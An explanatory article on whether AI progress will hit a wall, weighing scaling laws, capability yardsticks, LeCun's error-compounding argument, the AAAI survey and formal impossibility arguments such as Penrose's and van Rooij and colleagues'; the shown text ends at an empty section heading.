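# Can it be shown that AI progress will hit a wall? Arguments, evidence and what a demonstrated limit would look like

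## What does it mean to say that AI progress will hit a wall?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a wall is a point at which the capabilities of AI systems stop improving, or nearly stop, even though developers keep adding effort and resources. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus popularised the word with a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". It returned to the news in November 2024, when several outlets reported that the newest models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Whether AI will hit a wall matters to companies that build data centres and to governments that regulate AI.

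Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models with a program that feeds them enormous amounts of text in batches. After each batch, the program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the next piece of text slightly better. Computation, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic this takes. For years the main method of improving the models has been scaling, which means using larger models, more text and more computation. Researchers test the finished model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

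### Two verdicts from 2026

Two reports from Stanford University appear to disagree about the current state of this recipe. One comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which recruits a panel of researchers every five years to assess the field. The third panel published its report in November 2026, and Smith (2026) lists its twelve takeaways in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. In the first, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years and adds that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints".

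Seven months earlier a different team had opened the list of takeaways in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) with the words "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating". (HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A plateau is a period in which measured capability stays flat, whatever the cause.)

The two statements come from related groups. The AI Index began as an idea within AI100, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh is on both the Index's steering committee and the AI100 panel (for the panel's membership, see Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). The AI100 panel was writing about the text and computation that go into AI systems, while the Index team was writing about the systems' performance. Performance can keep rising as inputs become scarce if developers get more from each unit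 of input or find another input to increase.

The AI100 panel evidently thinks this is happening. In its sentence about constraints, it also describes the frontier shifting towards reasoning and "inference-time compute", the computation a trained model uses while answering a question. In the twelfth takeaway, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace holds.

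"Constraint" is also a milder word than those used in headlines. Constantin describes the finding under the heading "Scaling hits its limits". Her account is that new high-quality text is scarce and computation for the most advanced models costs too much. A high price is a reason to spend differently, but computing power can still grow. Stanford HAI reports that computing power for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so for computation, at least, the constraint cannot mean that supply has stopped growing.

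The Index team supports its sentence with figures on use (88% of organisations have adopted AI) and on performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, adds that success on Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. Gains of that size rule out a plateau on those tests in that period, but they do not establish acceleration. Acceleration means that the rate of progress is increasing, and two readings on one test give only a single rate, with nothing to compare it to. The Index's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, concede in the same report that benchmarks are saturating (their best scores are so near the maximum that they can barely register improvement) and that independent testing does not always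 confirm what developers report.

### Four claims under one word

People who predict a wall may have any of four things in mind.

1. Exhausted method: one way of building models has stopped improving at fixed inputs. Engineers go on refining it, but the same data and computation yield the same results as before.
2. Exhausted inputs: developers cannot get more text, chips, electricity or money, whatever the method might have done with them.
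3. Paradigm ceiling: a whole paradigm stops short of human-level ability, however much anyone feeds it. A paradigm is a family of methods that share a core recipe, such as large language models that developers train on text and then by reinforcement learning (practice on problems, with a reward for success).
4. Machine ceiling: no machine of any design can reach human-level ability.

The machine ceiling is by far the strongest of the four claims. If it exists, every paradigm has a ceiling too, whereas a ceiling on language models would not show whether designs that work in some other way have one. The claim is also hard to support, because the argument has to cover machines that nobody has thought of yet. It is the only one of the four that would permanently rule out human-level AI, and even then machines could keep improving below the ceiling, perhaps for a long time.

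The other claims all leave the field a way forward. If a method is exhausted, developers can enlarge the inputs or change the method. If the inputs are exhausted, they can use what they have more efficiently, and there seems to be some room for that. In its research chapter, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, a large commercial model, but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. The report attributes this to pruning, the removal of duplicates and careful curation alone. Comparable results on several benchmarks fall well short of showing that size no longer matters. A paradigm ceiling is more serious because somebody would have to invent a new paradigm, and inventions can't be scheduled. For a company that has invested in the old paradigm for ten years, a paradigm ceiling might differ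 little in practice from a machine ceiling.

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the next. For example, a shortage of text has no bearing on whether language models could reach human-level ability if the text existed. The AI100 takeaway concerns inputs and one method of using them, so it does not show that language models, or machines in general, have a ceiling.

"Human-level ability" is an ambiguous standard because current systems are above the human level at some tasks and below it at others. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that the best model reads analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Robots succeed at 12% of household tasks. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier. Anyone who asserts a paradigm ceiling therefore has to name the ability and the people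 whose performance sets the standard for it. Otherwise the dispute can't be settled, because one side can cite the clocks as evidence of a wall and the other can cite the medal as evidence against it.

### Slowdowns, stalls and shortages

A wall is also different from a slowdown, in which progress continues at a lower rate. A field that improves at half its old rate takes twice as long to reach a given level of performance. A field at a wall will not reach that level by the same route at all. The most exact tool for thinking about the difference is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a widely used version in 2022:

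L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that was not in its training data. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, a and b are positive constants, which researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results. The term A/N^a is the part of the error that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the part that comes from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however large the model and its data become. Some remaining error is to be expected because most sentences can continue in more than one way, and no predictor could always know which way the writer chose. The formula has no symbol for computation because it follows from N and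 D, since training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, the formula then gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, a loss of about 1.94. Make both the model and the data ten times larger, which takes a hundred times the computation, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Another hundredfold increase brings it to about 1.75. The first hundredfold step removed 0.12 and the next only 0.06. (Later researchers have fitted somewhat different constants, so the figures are best read as an illustration.)

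These are severe diminishing returns, in which each further gain takes more resources than the one before, but improvement doesn't stop at any point on the curve. The curve alone also doesn't determine how abilities will develop, because L measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can repair a program or prove a theorem, and the formula contains nothing that converts one into the other. For the same reason, E is a floor only under prediction error, and establishing whether it implies any ceiling on ability would need a separate argument.

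The formula helps separate a paradigm that stalls from one that runs out of resources. In a stall, N and D keep growing but the results stop improving, either because L is already close to E or because further reductions in L no longer bring new abilities. In a shortage, N and D stop growing while the two shrinking terms still have room to fall. The two cases could look identical on a chart of test scores. The obvious way to tell them apart is to supply more data and computation and see whether the model improves, but a shortage prevents that experiment. Only the stall strictly fits the definition of a wall as a barrier that persists while resources grow.

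According to Stanford HAI, the parameter counts that developers disclose have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the leading laboratories have stopped disclosing theirs. Independent analysts can still estimate training computation, which has continued to rise, but they cannot confidently place the newest models on the scaling curve without knowing the parameter count (N) and the amount of training data (D).

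The formula also leaves out a large part of current practice, because it describes training on text and has no term for the computation a model does while answering. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Letting such a model write for longer on a hard problem costs more but often produces a better answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the scaling of this kind of computation as widespread across multiple developers. Benchmark scores could therefore keep rising for a while this way even if the loss stopped falling, and the 2022 formula cannot be used to predict how far.

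### Two yardsticks for capability

To judge whether AI progress has slowed or stopped, researchers need to measure performance over several years on one scale. Two such measures are common in debates about whether AI will hit a wall.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its researchers collect tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. They time skilled people on these tasks, or in some cases estimate the time. Then they run the model on each task, usually more than once, and count its successes. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a falling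 S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply success drops off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model takes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% one. Unlike a percentage score, the measure has no maximum, but METR can only measure long horizons if it has enough long tasks.

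The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch's researchers jointly estimate a capability C for each model, and a difficulty d and slope s for each benchmark. The slope reflects how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. They choose the values that bring the predicted scores, 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − d))), as close as possible to the actual ones. A plain average would mislead because few models have results on every benchmark, and 50% on a hard test means more than 50% on an easy one. With Epoch's method, two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models link their benchmarks. Examiners use a similar technique to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch set the index's arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score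 of 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, not ratios.

Both measures rely on tasks that someone can score, and they track only output. If either stayed flat for two years, that would be good evidence of a plateau on the tasks it covers. It would not show whether the cause was an exhausted method, a shortage of chips, a ceiling on language models or a set of tests that had become too easy. Anyone who predicts a wall therefore has to say which of the four claims has been shown to be true, and how.

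## Why does showing that a wall might exist not show that one does?

None of the four claims amounts to a forecast without further premises, and people who predict a wall usually argue for only some of them. In full, the argument looks like this:

1. AI systems cannot keep improving without some ability C.
2. The current method, M, cannot supply C.
3. No successor to M that can supply C will arrive within a time T.

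Progress therefore stops for at least as long as T, counted from the day M has nothing more to give.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. Suppose somebody gives the first a 90% chance, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 30% if both the others are true. The whole argument then has a chance of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 19%. (Progress could still stop for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of chips.)

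A "may" in any premise carries over to the conclusion. If M may be unable to supply C, it follows only that progress may stop. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy similarly sorts claims about limits into definite ones and "may be" ones. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a "may be" claim when he told The Guardian of a "clear possibility that we will hit a wall". Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Bengio had in mind a difficulty that nobody foresees and that researchers fail to solve quickly, which covers premises 2 and 3. Bengio also called a stall "a minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely. His forecast is compatible with the wall in the headline only because he never claimed that the wall exists.

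The argument also depends on how widely one defines M. If M means training ever larger models on ever more text, premise 2 is quite plausible, but premise 3 is doubtful because reasoning models have already arrived. If M means every possible machine, premise 3 is automatically true because nothing is left to succeed M, but premise 2 amounts to the machine ceiling, the strongest of the four claims. One can easily argue for premise 2 using the narrow definition and then draw the conclusion using the wide one.

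### Missing abilities

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists eleven published arguments in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. They date from 1988 to 2019, and most are for premise 2. Two come from Gary Marcus's 2018 paper "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal". He argues that intelligence depends on prior knowledge that developers cannot currently build in, and that training a system to human level takes more data than anyone can collect. Six others are each about an ability that intelligence supposedly requires: causal models of the world, compositionality (grasping a new whole from familiar parts), symbolic rules, hierarchical structure like that of grammar, the transfer of lessons between tasks, and common sense. The remaining three are arguments from history.

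AI Impacts takes no stance on how strong the arguments are. It includes works that lend support to pessimism whether or not their authors drew that conclusion. In a note to its list of abilities, AI Impacts adds that one can dispute each entry by denying either that human-level intelligence requires the ability or that current methods cannot produce it.

The first kind of denial is easier than it may seem, because AI Impacts defines human-level AI by performance, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that did all that work without learning a symbolic rule would qualify. Anyone who uses symbolic rules as C must therefore name a task that no machine could do without them.

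For the second kind, the evidence is usually what systems could not do when the author was writing. Marcus was candid about this. Four of the section titles that AI Impacts cites from his paper begin with the words "Deep learning thus far". Past failures don't show that deep learning cannot do something unless someone also explains why the next system built with the same methods will fail too.

Even a complete explanation would not establish premise 1, which is about the abilities that further improvement requires. The catalogue covers the abilities that human-level intelligence requires. A model with no common sense might never replace a nurse, but it could keep improving at mathematics for years.

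### The premise about time

AI Impacts uses "current methods" to mean known techniques, with no "qualitatively new ideas", so eight of its eleven entries don't bear on how soon somebody might have such an idea. These eight are what forecasters call inside views, which are forecasts based on a causal account of the case at hand. The three historical entries are outside views, which are forecasts based on how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, has turned out.

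One of the three entries is from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who observes that some problems take a long time to solve. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, Rainer Weiss sketched the method that eventually detected them in 1967, and physicists first observed them in 2015. For more than sixty years, people have predicted that controlled nuclear fusion is forty years away. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is a similar problem and will take hundreds of years. The other two entries are the failure of earlier predictions of human-level AI and the number of decades-old tasks that remain unsolved. The catalogue lists open-ended question-answering as one of these unsolved tasks, but chatbots now do it routinely.

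These arguments do at least address premise 3, but their weakness is the choice of reference class. Brooks chose discoveries that took most of a century. Somebody else could choose changes of method within AI, where OpenAI's first reasoning model followed ChatGPT by less than two years. Neither choice is obviously right. The time it takes to make a small change to an existing method is a poor guide to how long a wholly new one takes. But a gravitational-wave detector is also a poor comparison, because thousands of people can modify and test software in an afternoon.

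Incentives also make a very long stall less likely. While scaling works, a company that moves its best researchers to something untried risks falling behind. If scaling stopped working, all the large developers would have a reason to look for a new paradigm at the same time, with far more money than the field had during earlier disappointments. They could still take a long time to find one. Decades of funding have not yet produced commercial fusion power, and a company that has just lost its investors' confidence may not have much to spend on research.

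### LeCun's error-accumulation argument

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has a much more exact argument for premise 2. A language model is autoregressive, which means that it writes one token, adds it to the text, and reads the whole text again to choose the next. LeCun pictures all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

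P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the chance of error at each token, e, is 1%, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being correct. LeCun (2024) put the formula on a lecture slide and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, a trade publication, he was still saying at New York University in September 2025 that autoregressive language models "are doomed".

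The formula is very sensitive to e:

| Error rate per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The argument assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before it, and that no later step can repair an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Fridman asked in reply whether a model might correct itself. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford computer science site, accepts the algebra but treats the dispute as empirical. It argues that if a model with recoverable errors fits real systems better,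 LeCun's formula does not describe those systems.

A simple calculation illustrates how much recovery matters. Suppose that a system goes wrong with probability e = 1% at each step but, once wrong, notices and repairs the damage with probability r = 20% at each later step. In the long run it is on track r/(e + r) of the time, which is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand. If one error in every hundred is beyond repair, the exponential decline returns, but at a rate of 0.01% per step instead of 1%. The chance of avoiding an error it can't repair is then still 99% after 100 steps and falls to 37% only after 10,000. The 20% is invented, and the calculation shows only that the decline depends on the rate of unrepaired errors, which can be much lower than the total error rate.

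Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, first accepted both assumptions and solved the formula for task length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a task with probability s up to a length of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 98% to 99% doubles the length at which the model succeeds half the time, from about 34 steps to about 69, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. The algebra LeCun uses to predict failure therefore also implies that, once p is high, small improvements greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. A pessimist can answer that each halving of the error rate only doubles the length, and may take far more resources than the last. The formula doesn't include resources, so it cannot settle that objection.

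The team then tested whether errors behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

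Errors also became more frequent as the task went on, which contradicts the first assumption and favours the pessimists. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. Models made more new errors when their history contained more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible, although the very large ones performed almost perfectly when a long history was free of errors. Prompting models to check their answers did not fully fix the problem.

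Reasoning models behaved differently. When the team switched on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Another test measured how many numbers each model could add up in a single turn while succeeding at least 80% of the time. Without written-out reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Applying LeCun's formula to GPT-5's result gives an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition.

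These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues call success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also point out that a model could in theory do the additions in the single-turn test in parallel, so 2,176 additions need not take 2,176 sequential steps. Their scores don't measure whether a model can repair its mistakes, because any slip in the running total counts as failure. Gemini Deep Think's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad provides some evidence on repair. A written proof can run to 2,000 tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of irreparably spoiling the proof, about two proofs in a billion would be correct. Either the rate of fatal errors is far below 1%, or the system recovers from most of its mistakes, or both.

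The argument shows only that a long enough task will fail at any fixed rate of unrepaired errors. That is also true of people, who manage long projects by checking their work. To prove that there is a ceiling, LeCun would have to give a value below which e cannot fall and show that important tasks are too long to complete at that error rate. Without both, the argument supports only the "may" version of premise 2.

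In any case, LeCun rejects premise 3. The "major redesign" in his slide is his own research programme. At the New York University seminar, he presented the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture as the better path. It predicts abstract descriptions of the world instead of the next token. In terms of the four claims, he believes language models have a paradigm ceiling.

### How far an argument should move a forecast

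Arguments of this kind may still count for something. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much. The answer depends on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, compared with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

Take somebody who starts with a 20% belief that AI progress will stall in the next few years. The evidence is that respected researchers publish arguments that it may. If a stall is coming, such arguments are very likely to appear, say with probability 95%. But they are also likely to appear if no stall is coming, because every method has visible faults and critics who point them out. Call that 80%. The revised belief is

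(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 23%

So the belief rises by three percentage points. The inputs are made up, but any two similar probabilities will give a small change.

Adding up many such arguments helps less than one might hope. If each of AI Impacts' eleven entries had the same ratio of 0.95 to 0.80, multiplying the ratios would raise belief from 20% to about 62%. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the arguments are independent, and AI Impacts warns that they may overlap. Six of the eleven cite the same paper by Marcus.

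Better evidence would rarely turn up unless there were a wall. For example, a researcher might name a task in advance and explain why no model of a certain kind will ever do it, and several developers might then fail at it with ten times the computation. If this had a 95% chance of happening with a wall and only 10% without one, the 20% belief in a wall would rise to about 70%. The researcher took a real risk of being wrong, which someone who says only that a wall "may" exist never does. A valid proof from true premises would raise the belief to 100%, because no such proof can exist for a false conclusion and the second probability would therefore be zero.

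### What the AAAI survey asked

Many discussions of the wall cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to its report, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches the full range of human abilities.

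AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory, and 53% were in North America. They are informed, but they all come from one society's community, and they chose whether to take part and which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The 76% is therefore a share of those who answered the question on AGI, and there may have been far fewer than 475 of them.

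Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the percentage to all 475 respondents and described the question as one about large language models. The question covered every current approach, not only language models, but it asked only about scaling them up, so it was narrower than the headline. A respondent who expected AGI within ten years from language models with one new component could still have ticked "very unlikely". Many respondents seem to have had additions in mind. In the reasoning section, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic.

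AAAI's question was thus about premise 2, with human-level ability as the goal, and the answers give that premise real support. It was not about whether progress would stop, and the rest of the report gives little sign that its writers expected it to. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists areas where the panel identified shortcomings, including long-term planning, continual learning (learning that carries on after training ends) and structured memory of past events. The panel treats these as research problems. The report's chapter on AI with a physical body even states that there "seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance or beyond.

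The date of the AAAI panel's work also matters, because it ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. According to Live Science, some respondents saw it as a sign of trouble that GPT-5 had not yet appeared. OpenAI released it in August 2025. It disappointed many users, and Landymore describes its benchmark gains as marginal, but it completed five times as many additions as its nearest rival in the test by Sinha and colleagues.

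### The burden on optimists

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered the reports of November 2024 by posting "there is no wall". That is also a definite claim, and it needs as much support as the claim that a wall exists. The post is weak evidence because Altman's company depends on investors, which gave him reason to write it whether or not it was true. Fortune (2025) notes that optimistic forecasts from AI executives help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy.

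The lack of a demonstrated wall is only weak evidence against one, because if a wall lies five years ahead, we probably wouldn't be able to demonstrate it yet. If the chance of having no demonstration today is 95% with a wall and 100% without one, the lack of a demonstration lowers a 20% belief in a wall to about 19%. Actual progress is better evidence. When a model gains an ability, this refutes any claim that a wall would block that ability, but not claims about other abilities.

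Investors and governments can act before either side proves its case. If AI progress has a one-in-five chance of stalling, a lender has good reason to ask what would happen to a half-finished data centre, and a regulator still has good reason to prepare for more capable systems. But it is a mistake for either side to treat the other's failure to prove its case as proof of its own.

However, the two sides have different tasks. Someone arguing for a wall needs to find only one ability C for which all three premises hold. An optimist who wants to rule out a wall has to show that at least one premise fails for each C, including the unforeseen difficulty that worries Bengio.

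## Can mathematics prove that AI will stop short?

A proof would settle the dispute, and there are precedents for one. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can solve certain problems. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a limit on how much information a noisy channel can carry, and engineers have worked with it ever since. Several researchers have tried to show that a similar limit rules out human-level AI.

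### Five kinds of limit

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models by the obstacle they allege. The goal in every case is human-level language generation. He concedes that this is hard to define and suggests one possible standard: people, including experts who check facts and reasoning, cannot tell the system's language from a person's. His five obstacles are:

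1. Uncomputable: no program can generate language at human level, however long it runs.
2. Intractable: a program could do it but would take too long.
3. Unlearnable: a fast enough program exists, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data.
4. Unrepresentable: no choice of parameters would turn a language model into such a program.
5. Category error: human use of language is not computation, so no computation could amount to it.

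Here "too long" means longer than polynomial time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30. A machine that takes a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to complete 10^30 steps.

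The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an argument from intractability in a book published in 2000. It concerns the frame problem, which is how to work out which of one's beliefs an action affects. Someone who moves a cup, for example, does not stop to ask whether the walls have changed colour. The general form of the problem is intractable. Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy reads him as arguing only that human-level language may be intractable.

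Guerzhoy's examples of unlearnability arguments include a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn to write accurately about the world because it has no contact with it. They predicted that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and nor could any other model trained purely on text. GPT-3 could do such sums the same year.

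The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Bender and others, suggests that language models are unrepresentable in Guerzhoy's sense, meaning that they lack the capacity. He takes it as a comparison with n-gram models, which choose each word by looking up what usually followed the last few words. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, because the correct digit may depend on digits too far back for the model to use. The comparison is weak because mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, and n-gram models lack that flexibility.

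Bender and Koller also made a category-error argument, that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They allowed that images, or computer code paired with its output, might supply what text lacks. Guerzhoy finds that arguments of this kind are hard to state formally, so no theorem can support or refute them. Such arguments also have little bearing on whether AI progress will hit a wall, because a system could keep improving at every task while philosophers denied that its words meant anything.

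Guerzhoy further divides the claims of uncomputability and intractability into definite claims and "may be" claims. A claim that human-level language is intractable needs a proof, whereas a claim that it may be intractable is a conjecture or an intuition. Sceptics often leave unclear which kind of claim they are making, or even which obstacle they have in mind. For example, Gary Marcus's view that language requires symbolic reasoning could mean that current designs lack the capacity for it, which would leave room for a new design, or that no neural network of any size could do it in a feasible time.

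Many of the arguments are about learning, even when they seem to make a stronger claim. Yann LeCun, for example, complains that language models have no model of the world. A large enough network could contain one, so the dispute is whether training on text would produce it. Guerzhoy also finds that even the arguments he can state formally are far from proof, usually because cognitive science is not developed enough or because the available theorems cover only the hardest cases of a problem.

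### Penrose's argument from Gödel

The best-known argument for uncomputability comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who set it out in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989. It rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every theorem, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G about numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G". Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Penrose argues from this as follows.

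1. Suppose that F captures everything a human mathematician can establish.
2. The mathematician studies F and sees that G is true.
3. F cannot prove G.
4. So F did not capture everything the mathematician can establish. Since F could have been any such system, no program can match the mathematician.

The standard reply is that step 2 is too strong. The mathematician can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To drop the "if", the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove about itself. There is little reason to think that people could know this about a system complicated enough to describe a whole mathematical mind. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic that looked sound to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

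Also, Gödel's theorem limits only what a system can prove without error. A language model whose output is plausible but sometimes wrong isn't a consistent formal system, and neither is a person.

Penrose can avoid this problem by holding that human thought does something no ordinary computer can do. Guerzhoy therefore classifies the argument as a definite claim of uncomputability that often rests on a category error. But the evidence for Penrose's claim about human thought would have to come from the physics of the brain, since Gödel's theorem can't supply it.

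### A proof that human-like AI is unlearnable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious recent attempt at a proof. They claim to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, and they reject the idea that such systems are inevitable if developers keep training on more data. The proof covers every method of machine learning, including those not yet invented, so in practice it comes close to the machine ceiling.

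They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, and they contain no errors or bias. She has to find a program of length at most K, running an algorithm A, such that

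Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that is human-like in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is therefore the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. That margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and with n = 100 a success rate of 25.01% could be enough. Ingenia needs to succeed only with non-negligible probability, not every time.

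Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately gave Ingenia perfect data and almost no standard to meet. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be harder still. They also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so an algorithm that behaves like a person does exist, and the difficulty is finding it.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve one problem quickly could use the solution to solve another. The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that pair a string x of n bits with a single bit y, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x without error, or no program of that length is right more often than

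1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−a))

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the advantage over tossing a coin would be one part in 2^100. The problem is to say which of the two is the case. The reduction has four steps.

1. Assume that a learning method M solves Ingenia's problem in polynomial time.
2. Give M examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x in the role of the situation and y in the role of the behaviour.
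3. Test the program that M returns on fresh examples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

When a perfect program exists, M has a real chance on each run of finding a program that does better than guessing, but when none exists, M can't find one. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability, and a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

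The team must also show that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that it is NP-hard, using reductions that may make random choices. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as deciding whether a school timetable with no clashes exists. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP. Together, the two results imply that if M existed, a fast randomised algorithm would solve every problem in NP with only a small chance of error.

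Almost no complexity theorist believes that such algorithms exist, but nobody has proved that they don't. The conclusion that M is impossible therefore depends on an unproven assumption, usually written NP ⊄ BPP. This is a minor weakness, because most of modern cryptography could be broken if the assumption were false.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual use but wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

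### What the proof covers

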